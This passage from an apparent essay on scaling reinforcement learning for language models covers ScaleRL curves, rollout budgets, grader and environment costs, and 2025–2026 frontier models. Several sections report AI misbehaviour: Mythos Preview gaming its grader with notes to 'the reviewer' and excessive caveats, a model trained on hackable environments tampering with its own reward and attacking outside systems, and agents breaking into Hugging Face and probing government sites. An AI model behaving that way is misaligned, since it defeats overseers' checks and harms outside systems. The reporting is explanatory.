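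Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these versions reached the same ceiling to within 2 percentage points, about the margin of error estimated from three repeated runs. They differed mostly in speed. Going back to DAPO's loss, for example, reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with the rest of the recipe in place, although it still helped a larger one. The effect of a single choice therefore depends on the others, and a ceiling measured with one recipe is weak evidence about RL in general.

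With a sound recipe, the ceiling still rose when the researchers used longer rollouts, larger batches or a stronger model:

| ScaleRL run | GPU-hours to half the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Longer rollouts, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Larger batch, 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters | 4,242 | 71.0% |

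Longer rollouts and larger batches each added 3.5 points, but the model then needed more than four times as much compute to make half of its total gain. Replacing the smaller base model with Scout added 10 points, and Scout passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that a better pretrained model gains more from RL, although Scout and the smaller model differ in other ways besides the amount of pretraining.

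In slides for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Khatri and colleagues warn that developers "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer". Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so more compute would have made it worse. A better recipe could therefore change both the ceiling of OpenAI's curves and the slopes that Ord measured.

### How well early curves predicted the largest runs

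For the largest run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500. They then continued training to 100,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. For Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and successfully predicted the results up to 45,000.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the type of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when the researchers fitted it to the same part of the smaller model's run, and 74% when they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%.

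But these predictions were fairly easy. By the fitted values, the smaller model had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. Even if it had started from a pass rate of zero, the second half of the run could have added only about 3 percentage points. The Scout prediction was somewhat harder, since the model went from about 90% to 98% of its gain while its compute nearly tripled. Both results show that the sigmoid describes a run that is levelling off, but they are weaker evidence that a developer could have predicted the ceiling while most of the gain was still ahead.

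### Why the middle looks like a straight line

A sigmoid bends upwards before C_mid and downwards after it, so it is nearly straight around C_mid. The table below compares the curve with a straight line that meets it at half and at twice C_mid. It uses the fitted values for the largest run with the smaller model, and the figures are shares of the total gain.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
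|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 9% | −3% |
| 5,500 | 24% | 24% |
| 10,900 | 50% | 50% |
| 21,800 | 76% | 76% |
| 43,600 | 91% | 103% |
| 109,000 | 98% | 138% |

Between 5,500 and 21,800 GPU-hours, the line and the curve never differ by more than about 1% of the total gain, which is too little to notice in a noisy RL run. Above that range, the line predicts more improvement than the model can ever reach. Below it, the line predicts no improvement from small runs that do bring some.

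A developer who extrapolates from only the early part of the curve will underestimate later gains and might abandon RL just as it is starting to work. A line through the sigmoid's values at 2,700 and 5,500 GPU-hours predicts 53% of the gain at 21,800 GPU-hours, while the sigmoid gives 76%.

Fitting a sigmoid doesn't determine the ceiling if all the data come from the middle of the curve, because sigmoids with different ceilings can fit the same data. For example, a second sigmoid with a 50% larger total gain and a gentler slope can differ from the first by no more than 2.5% of the first's total gain between 5,500 and 21,800 GPU-hours. If the first curve's total gain is 30 percentage points, the two differ by less than one point over that range.

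In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. After 200 steps, a sigmoid and a straight line both fitted the scores almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other began to level off and the line increasingly overestimated its scores.

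Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had tested their models mainly on problems from the training collection, where performance is easier to predict than on a different kind of task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues showed in a simplified mathematical model of RL that both curves are good approximations over a limited range, so a good straight-line fit is poor evidence that the ceiling is far away.

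When Meta announced its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it published a chart in which pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. The chart shows that Meta's RL was stable over that range, but not how the model would do on new tasks or whether another tenfold increase in steps would bring the same gain.

A single score can also fail to show what RL has changed. On mathematics, Cheng, Huang and colleagues mostly found that RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024, similar to Yue and colleagues' results. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, RL on mathematics alone raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Across six benchmarks, about 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used an approach absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Many of those approaches may have been rare in the original model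 rather than new, since 16 attempts is a small sample.

### How many rollouts to sample

A developer with more RL compute can run more updates, include more problems in each update, or make more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, compared these options in about 120,000 hours of experiments on Nvidia H200 chips. They measured compute in rollouts:

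total rollouts = problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates

With a total of a million rollouts and 32 problems per update, a developer can run about 3,900 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, or 61 updates with 512. More rollouts per problem give a more reliable estimate of which attempts to reinforce, but leave fewer updates to improve the model.

The main experiments used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. The model initially solved the easier problems in 30 to 60% of attempts and the harder ones in at most about 6%. The researchers tried between 8 and 2,048 rollouts per problem. On both sets, the best number of rollouts rose with the compute budget and then stopped rising. With few rollouts per problem, the model improved quickly at first but soon levelled off, while with more it kept improving for longer. On the easier problems,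 512 rollouts worked best at the largest budgets, and increasing the number to 2,048 brought no further benefit.

The best number of rollouts per problem stopped rising earlier on the harder set, even though successes are rarer there. With very large groups of rollouts, much of the compute went to problems that the model still couldn't solve. The model did better with more updates on the problems it could already solve some of the time.

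On easier problems, the extra rollouts mostly made the model more reliable, raising the share of problems it solved in all four attempts. On harder problems, they mainly raised the share it solved at least once in four attempts.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of more rollouts per problem to less interference, where an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. The model's pass rate on some of the easier problems fell to near zero, although it had solved them at least 30% of the time before training. Progress was more even across problems with 128 rollouts per problem than with 8, at the same total compute.

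Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem had hardly any effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed. Their result is compatible with that of Cheng, Xie and colleagues, who saw the advantage of more rollouts per problem mostly at larger compute budgets and over a much wider range of rollout counts.

A small set of problems also limits how much extra rollouts can help. When the researchers cut the easier training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of rollouts stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. The limit also varied between models. Two others, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, stopped improving or got worse on easier problems at 128 rollouts. The advice to use more rollouts as the budget grows looks sound for mathematics problems with checkable answers, but other developers shouldn't assume that 512 is the right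 number for their own training.

### Paying for the grader

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (July 2026) examines how to divide a fixed amount of compute between generating rollouts, updating the model and grading. Its experiments used Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two rollouts per problem and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. With simple rule-based graders, the best runs with the 3-billion-parameter model used about 72% of their compute for updates. When a second model graded the reasoning step by step, the share was about 44%.

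These percentages probably reflect the accounting more than the best way to train. Using the usual 2 operations per parameter per token for generation and 6 for an update, and the study's discount of about 15% for LoRA, training on every generated token gives an update share of

5.1 / (2 + 5.1) = 72%

Adding a 7-billion-parameter grader that reads everything the 3-billion-parameter model writes lowers the share to about 43%. Almost any run with these settings would have similar figures, however well it worked.

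The differences in performance were also too small to support a general rule. The best average scores with the five grading methods ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 test questions, a test size at which chance produces an error of about 2 points. In an appendix, predicting the average reward worked better than any of the fitted curves. The paper presents its method only as a way to choose further experiments, with no guarantee of a better model.

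Its accounting is still useful for estimating how much compute RL needs on tasks that a program can't grade. In the example above, the grader would take about 40% of the compute, which a developer would miss by counting only generation and updates.

### A game in which the trend briefly reversed

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested RL on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They trained small neural networks from scratch, without pretraining. They then compared the networks' scores on the same game levels and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players.

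Elo ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. A lead of that size means winning about four comparisons out of five. The researchers fitted scaling laws to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP and used them to predict the best network size at ten times as much compute. The predictions were 31% too high for Starpilot and 3% too high for Craftax, but neither error would have reduced performance much. The researchers also extended the Elo trends to a final run in each game at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the largest budget used for the fit. Both networks finished about 80 Elo points below the prediction, a modest error for such a large extrapolation.

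Average game scores were much harder to predict than Elo ratings. An Elo rating has no upper limit, while a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so two researchers using different measures could disagree about whether the same progress was slowing. Neither measure translates directly into the useful work a developer cares about.

In Craftax, the larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the networks first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another takes little extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from training on more gameplay for the same compute.

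Zheng and colleagues argue from this against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary RL environments. One temporary reversal in one game doesn't prove such a broad claim, especially since the overall trend in Craftax still predicted results well. But it does show how a developer relying on a few small runs could choose the wrong model size. In Cheng, Xie and colleagues' mathematics experiments, improvement on some tasks came at the expense of others, which suggests that language models can have related problems.

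### From public runs to frontier runs

ScaleRL's largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The 200,000 chips that xAI used for Grok 4 would provide that many in half an hour, or perhaps an hour or two of equivalent compute, since ScaleRL used newer chips. Frontier RL may therefore run into instabilities or limits that no public experiment is large enough to reveal. Leading developers may also have solved problems that still limit the public recipes.

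A more basic difference is that the public experiments mostly keep the base model and the problems fixed, while frontier developers change both. Meta says it greatly increased training compute on coding tasks for Muse Spark 1.2 and also made the training environments more varied (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). If new environments raise the performance ceiling, they can start producing gains before the gains from the previous training setup have completely levelled off.

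This could help explain why OpenAI's curves look so much longer. In ScaleRL's largest run with the smaller model, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain took about 5 times more compute. By Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, going from 20% to 80% on AIME took thousands of times more. The comparison is rough because the first range is a share of the total gain and the second is a test score. OpenAI may have used a slower method, or it may have kept adding problems and improving its recipe as compute grew. In the second case, its charts show the combined effect of several changes, so Ord's slope doesn't measure the effect of compute alone.

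Agentic RL, in which a model learns to complete long tasks with tools, is even harder to judge from this evidence. Khatri and colleagues left it for future work, and the language-model experiments of Cheng, Xie and colleagues used problems that the model answers in one turn. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual agentic setup, in which a model takes many turns before it gets a single pass-or-fail reward. A useful search on turn 3 may therefore get no credit because of a mistake on turn 40.

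In RL without language models, Hilton and colleagues found that task length changed the coefficient of the compute-optimal scaling relationship but not its exponent. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on how many turns to allow an agent during training, cites this result. If the same holds for language-model agents, longer tasks would change how much compute a developer needs, while the best allocation would still shift with the budget in a similar way. That would be more encouraging than Ord's suggestion that RL becomes less efficient as rollouts grow, but the evidence comes from much simpler learners.

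The public runs therefore give a developer good reason to test several recipes at small scale and to expect diminishing gains from repeating the same problems. They can't show whether the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute at a frontier laboratory will be worthwhile. Outsiders would need a large agentic run that kept the base model and environments fixed, with a curve showing how performance on tasks outside the training set changed with compute.

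## Limits on reinforcement learning other than compute

Most public RL experiments use mathematics problems that already exist and come with answers. A developer that wants to train an agent to do accounting or maintain software first has to obtain suitable tasks, the software the agent will work in and a grader that can tell good work from bad. More chips do little to help with this. They also do little to reduce the time RL takes, because the model has to finish an attempt before anyone can grade it.

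### What tasks and environments cost

An RL environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, and one of its tasks might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. Each task combines a prompt with a grader, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often has only one, such as fixing a fault in a particular version of a program.

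Developers can produce coding tasks largely automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection, began with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from GitHub. A language model works out how to install each program, and software then runs its tests. A task is kept only if at least one test fails before the change, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. This filtering left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the pull requests. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model. Developers can get more tasks from the same code by having a model insert new bugs.

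Office work has no comparable archive, so people have to build most of the tasks. The two articles give these typical prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

A developer that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

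More than 35 start-ups sell environments, according to Kourabi and Patel, and nearly all have fewer than 20 employees. Older data companies such as Surge and Mercor supply the doctors, lawyers and other experts who design tasks and write solutions. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that RL made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, another of these data companies, by February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

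Leading developers can afford these prices. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. They put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research and development compute at about $19 billion.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more per task because training on a bad one is so expensive. They assume 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

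64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $480

If a developer uses the task in five runs, the compute costs $2,400, and saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense. The three work at Mechanize, which sells environments. Their $15 figure is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4. If a developer's own compute cost a tenth of that, the total would be $240, and cheap tasks would look much more reasonable.

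The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about the quality of training tasks than their price. They found it fairly easy to hire experts, but hard to supervise them and to make sure they weren't handing in a language model's work. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 to 3% of attempts at a task, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reached about 70%. A developer whose model improves quickly therefore needs a continuing supply of harder tasks. If the model never solves a task, the task may be impossible, and the developer may have to pay another expert to check by attempting it.

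### Environments written by models

In 2026, researchers greatly increased the number of environments that models could write. *Agent World Model*, from February, describes a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments in areas such as shopping, finance and travel. By November, Jiang, Wu and colleagues had used models to build 5,465 environments covering 223 applications (*LegoEnv*, 2026). They assembled each environment from reusable parts, so one repair could fix many environments. A round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%.

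RL in these environments modestly raised the AutomationBench score of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, from 37.6% to 40.3%. An older Qwen model of the same size went from 16% to 32% after training on worked solutions, but it started much lower, so this doesn't show that training on worked solutions is better than RL.

Developers can also use software to adapt environments they already own. *EnvHarness* (2026) reports gains of up to 6.5 points from RL in environments altered this way. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model redesigns the training environment. The paper warns that simply making the environment harder can leave the trained model with nothing to learn from.

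Anthropic's experience suggests that checking reinforcement learning environments is now harder than producing them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was making environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could cheat. Automated review helped, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of its warnings. Better models will probably write more environments, but developers will benefit from them only if checking also improves.

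### Graders and how models exploit them

Unit tests show whether a program works, but not whether another engineer would want to maintain it. A legal memo or a set of slides may have no test. Developers can instead use a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model applies to each attempt. People still write most rubrics, according to Kourabi and Patel, though some companies are trying to have models write them. A rubric can also give credit for individual steps of a long task, if its author knows what a good step looks like. *RLAnything* (2026) describes a system that improves both the grading model and the model it grades during RL, and reports substantial gains in computer use and coding.

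Grading errors do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose the model really succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the grader wrongly passes a share f of the failures. The share of rewarded attempts that deserve their reward is

p / [p + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On a task that the model solves half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are correct, but on a task that it solves 2% of the time, only 29% are. Random grading errors partly cancel out over many rollouts, but errors that the model can learn to trigger do not, because RL reinforces whatever fooled the grader, and the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts rises. Researchers call this reward hacking.

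Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as their main concern about quality. For example, a model may search for a published solution or look at a later version of the code in which the bug is already fixed. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

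Anthropic later took 80 real environments it knew were open to cheating and trained a model on them. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. Anthropic used only flawed environments, so the experiment can't show how much harm a smaller share of them would do in an ordinary run. It still gives developers a strong reason to discard doubtful environments, even when tasks are scarce.

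### Whether skills carry over

Bad habits learned in RL clearly spread to other tasks, but the evidence on useful skills is mixed. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models improved on about 90% of Epoch AI's benchmarks, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL on mathematics alone helped with BoxNet, a non-mathematical task. But R1 gained little on factual questions, and Zhang and colleagues' small models applied their arithmetic in a new setting only if pretraining had included enough examples of that setting. None of these studies measured, for example, how much RL on coding helps with accounting.

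People who sell training tasks tend to think transfer is limited. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's environment products, told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are "fundamental limitations". Both would sell more if every skill needed its own tasks. Developers keep buying tasks in new fields, which fits the sellers' view, but they might do so even if transfer were good, because direct practice would still help more.

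The cost of weak transfer can be roughly estimated using GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, which covers 44 occupations. If each occupation needed as many tasks as DeepSeek used for coding, a developer would need about 1.1 million tasks. At $1,000 each, they would cost $1.1 billion. Checking each task for an hour would occupy about 540 experts for a year. A leading developer could manage that, but it would need harder tasks for its next model, and many kinds of professional work take longer than an hour to check. On these numbers, weak transfer would make RL slower and more expensive to extend but would not stop it.

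### Waiting for long rollouts

If a rollout takes 10 hours and each update waits for it, a 30-day run has time for at most

30 × 24 / 10 = 72 rounds

The actual number would be lower, because the updates take time too.

| Time per rollout | Maximum rounds in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4,320 |
| 1 hour | 720 |
| 10 hours | 72 |
| 3 days | 10 |

At 10 hours per round, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take almost 12 years. With more chips, a developer can run more rollouts in each round but can't fit more rounds into the same time. Larger rounds make up for some of this. Microsoft used only about 90 steps of RL to turn Phi-4-reasoning into Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The 72 rounds that fit into 30 days may therefore be enough to make a model more reliable at something it can nearly do, but they leave little time for it to build a new skill in stages.

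Physical experiments are slower still. Kourabi and Patel note that many biology experiments take days, and that a single one can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts at one problem would cost $64,000.

Asynchronous training, such as PipelineRL, avoids the wait by updating the model on finished rollouts while the longer ones continue with the new parameters. Kourabi and Patel say this can double the number of updates in the same time. But several versions of the model then generate each long rollout. With an update every 10 minutes, a 10-hour rollout would span about 60 versions, and its final score would be a less reliable guide to how the current version should change. To save time, the software also reuses calculations that earlier versions made for the text so far, and these no longer quite match the new parameters. Short rollouts finish first, so the early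 updates may also favour quick tasks.

Asynchronous training keeps the chips busy, but it doesn't make a long task finish sooner. If an update changes how the model starts a 10-hour task, the developer has to wait 10 hours to see whether the change helped. In 30 days, at most 72 such changes can each build on the result of the last, however many updates the software makes in between. A developer can get feedback sooner by splitting the task into parts and grading each one, but this requires a grader that can judge unfinished work.

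### Safety pauses in 2026

During RL, a capable model runs code and uses tools over a huge number of attempts, so security problems affect RL more directly than pretraining. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

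Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer. By 31 August it had resumed most RL, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring software.

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. This was the company's second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI resumed RL on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It announced the resumption on 23 October and said it had barred internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

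OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 12% in that time, which is small compared with the tenfold increases that determine the returns to RL. Stricter monitoring requires extra compute for as long as it continues. Fortune (2026) describes tools both companies have built that can stop a model's activity automatically, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers.

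Moving compute back to pretraining won't necessarily avoid such delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

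## What the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 show

Leading developers publish benchmark scores with each new model but say little about how they trained it. Outsiders have to combine a few official statements with their own compute estimates to work out whether a gain came from pretraining or RL. The models' overall capabilities are easier to compare. Epoch AI combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Most recent scores have a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 3 points either way, so a one-point difference between two models means little.

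### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model with a larger pretraining run than GPT-4o's. Its ECI score was 138, about 8 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and higher than that of any earlier non-reasoning model. The extra pretraining probably accounts for much of the improvement, though OpenAI may also have improved its data and methods.

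GPT-4.5 disappointed people because reasoning models were already more capable. o1 had scored 143 on the ECI two months earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 3.6, and he called this a big disaster from OpenAI's point of view. GPT-4.5 was 3 points ahead of Sonnet 3.6 on the ECI, so its weakness was in coding, the skill customers cared about most, rather than in general ability.

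DeepSeek's V3 and R1 can be usefully compared because they share a base model. V3 scored 133 and R1 scored 140, so DeepSeek gained almost 7 points from reasoning training that took about 5.5% as much chip time as the base model. OpenAI gained 8 points by pretraining a larger model. R1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5, although the confidence intervals overlap and R1 requires much longer answers.

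xAI used large amounts of compute for both pretraining and RL in Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model to take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI's launch chart suggested that RL accounted for about half. Grok 4 scored 147 on its release in July 2025, the same as o3, released three months earlier, and 3 points below GPT-5, released a month later. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

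If half of Grok 4's compute went into RL, its RL used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 15,000 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Yet Grok 4 scored only 8 points more than Grok 3, not much more than the difference between V3 and R1. The comparison is crude because the two companies used different methods, xAI may have changed more than the RL between its models, and a point near the top of the scale may be harder to gain than one lower down. Still, it fits Ord's argument that the first RL compute was unusually productive, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL compute was still as productive at the frontier in mid-2025 as it had been for DeepSeek.

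### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run

Every earlier GPT model had taken more compute to train than the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The estimate comes from outside OpenAI and covers only the final training run.

Epoch AI begins its explanation with reasoning training, which it says lets a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train afterwards. With the newer methods, $20 million of pretraining followed by the same $2 million of further training could produce an equally good model for about a ninth of the total cost. The dollar figures are round numbers for illustration, and the factor of ten comes from the kind of benchmark comparison that Ho and Berg made.

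The compute saving explains how a smaller training run could beat GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or used the saved compute for much more RL. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the spare compute for experiments. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI was under pressure to release one soon. RL also needs a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes more compute with a larger model. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run, though it could have got one by distilling a larger model.

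Chips were also in short supply. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. You estimated that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 GPUs, probably more, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 for all its research and customers.

On this account, OpenAI chose a smaller pretraining run because RL gave better returns at the time, so GPT-5 is not evidence that larger runs had stopped working. OpenAI's total compute did not fall either. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Some of that paid for the experiments that made RL work, so comparing only the final runs understates the cost of substituting RL for pretraining.

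GPT-5 was also part of a longer pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would have grown about 56-fold in that time, but they didn't necessarily produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over three times GPT-4's compute and didn't clearly beat its competitors. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl likewise concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains on hard science and mathematics questions had come largely without larger training runs. For a couple of years, then, developers substituted other things for larger runs, including RL, longer reasoning, better data and many experiments.

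Epoch AI did not expect this to last. By one estimate, developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months, so it would soon take up a large part of the budget. Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. But it said shortages of pretraining data or RL environments could hold training back for longer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Leaked material suggested that it belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's previous best, the Opus models. Anthropic attributed the improvement to human research without giving details, so how much came from the larger size can only be inferred.

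The improvement was large by Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks and can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's scores. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic's models had improved by 15.7 points a year. In a fit that lets the trend change at Opus 4.6, the rate after it was 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. Mythos came two months later, and

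2 months × 4.3 = 8.6 months

of progress at the old rate.

That figure depends heavily on where the new trend starts. If it starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, progress was only 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic later estimated that Mythos was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. This is still a striking result for one model, but one or two new points are very little evidence of how fast future progress will be.

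Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos and was only 1 point above the earlier trend, within the normal scatter. Opus 4.7 would probably have gained more if Anthropic had found a method that improved every model, which points to something specific to Mythos, such as its size. But the two models were probably in development at the same time, so Opus 4.7 had little opportunity to benefit from Mythos. In Epoch AI's scores, the Opus models rose from 155 in February to 162 for Opus 5 in late July, about 14 points a year. The jump at Mythos had not put Anthropic's other models on a faster trend by then. Anthropic may have trained later Opus models on text written by Mythos, in which case the larger model helped keep them on trend.

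Targeted RL explains the cyber results better than size alone. Mythos gained most in cyberattacks, a good deal in software engineering and less in most other areas, whereas a larger pretraining run usually brings broader and more even gains. Hacking also suits RL unusually well, because there is plenty of real software to practise on and a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had suitable test environments because it checks its models for dangerous skills, and its models were good enough at programming to succeed sometimes from the start, which RL requires.

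This explanation is inferred from the pattern of scores, not from any published account of the training. If it is right, and the training environments mattered more than the base model, other developers should be able to reach similar cyber skills with smaller models by about spring 2027. If they don't, that would suggest that RL needed a base model as good as Mythos's.

Targeted RL on cyberattacks can't easily explain why Mythos was so far above trend on an index of many benchmarks. A larger base model probably contributed to the general improvement, and RL to the especially strong results in cybersecurity. Each may also have increased the benefit of the other, as in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, where models with more pretraining gained more from the same RL.

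### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already introduced GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kantrowitz (2026) calls it a new foundational model in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 "Spud," AI Model Moats*, and Brockman told him it was "a beginning point" for a series. GPT-5.5 scored about 2 points higher on the ECI than GPT-5.4 had seven weeks earlier, roughly what the existing trend would predict. The more expensive Pro version gained 3 points.

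GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI told reporters that its training run was the company's largest ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a similar number and said 400,000 GPUs were planned for what comes next.

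OpenAI has said little about where GPT-6 Astra's gains came from. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretraining run. Brockman declined to discuss internal details but said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size and that the model's knowledge runs to April 2026. That date shows that OpenAI trained Astra on recent text, but it doesn't establish that Astra was a new pretraining run, because a developer can also add recent text to an older base model.

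Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The cost is simply the number of chips multiplied by the time and a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour, and the article doesn't explain where the time comes from. If the time is right, it also allows a rough estimate of compute. One of these chips can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 15 to 35% of that speed, the range Epoch AI assumes for pretraining,

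100,000 chips × 90 to 120 days ≈ 3 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

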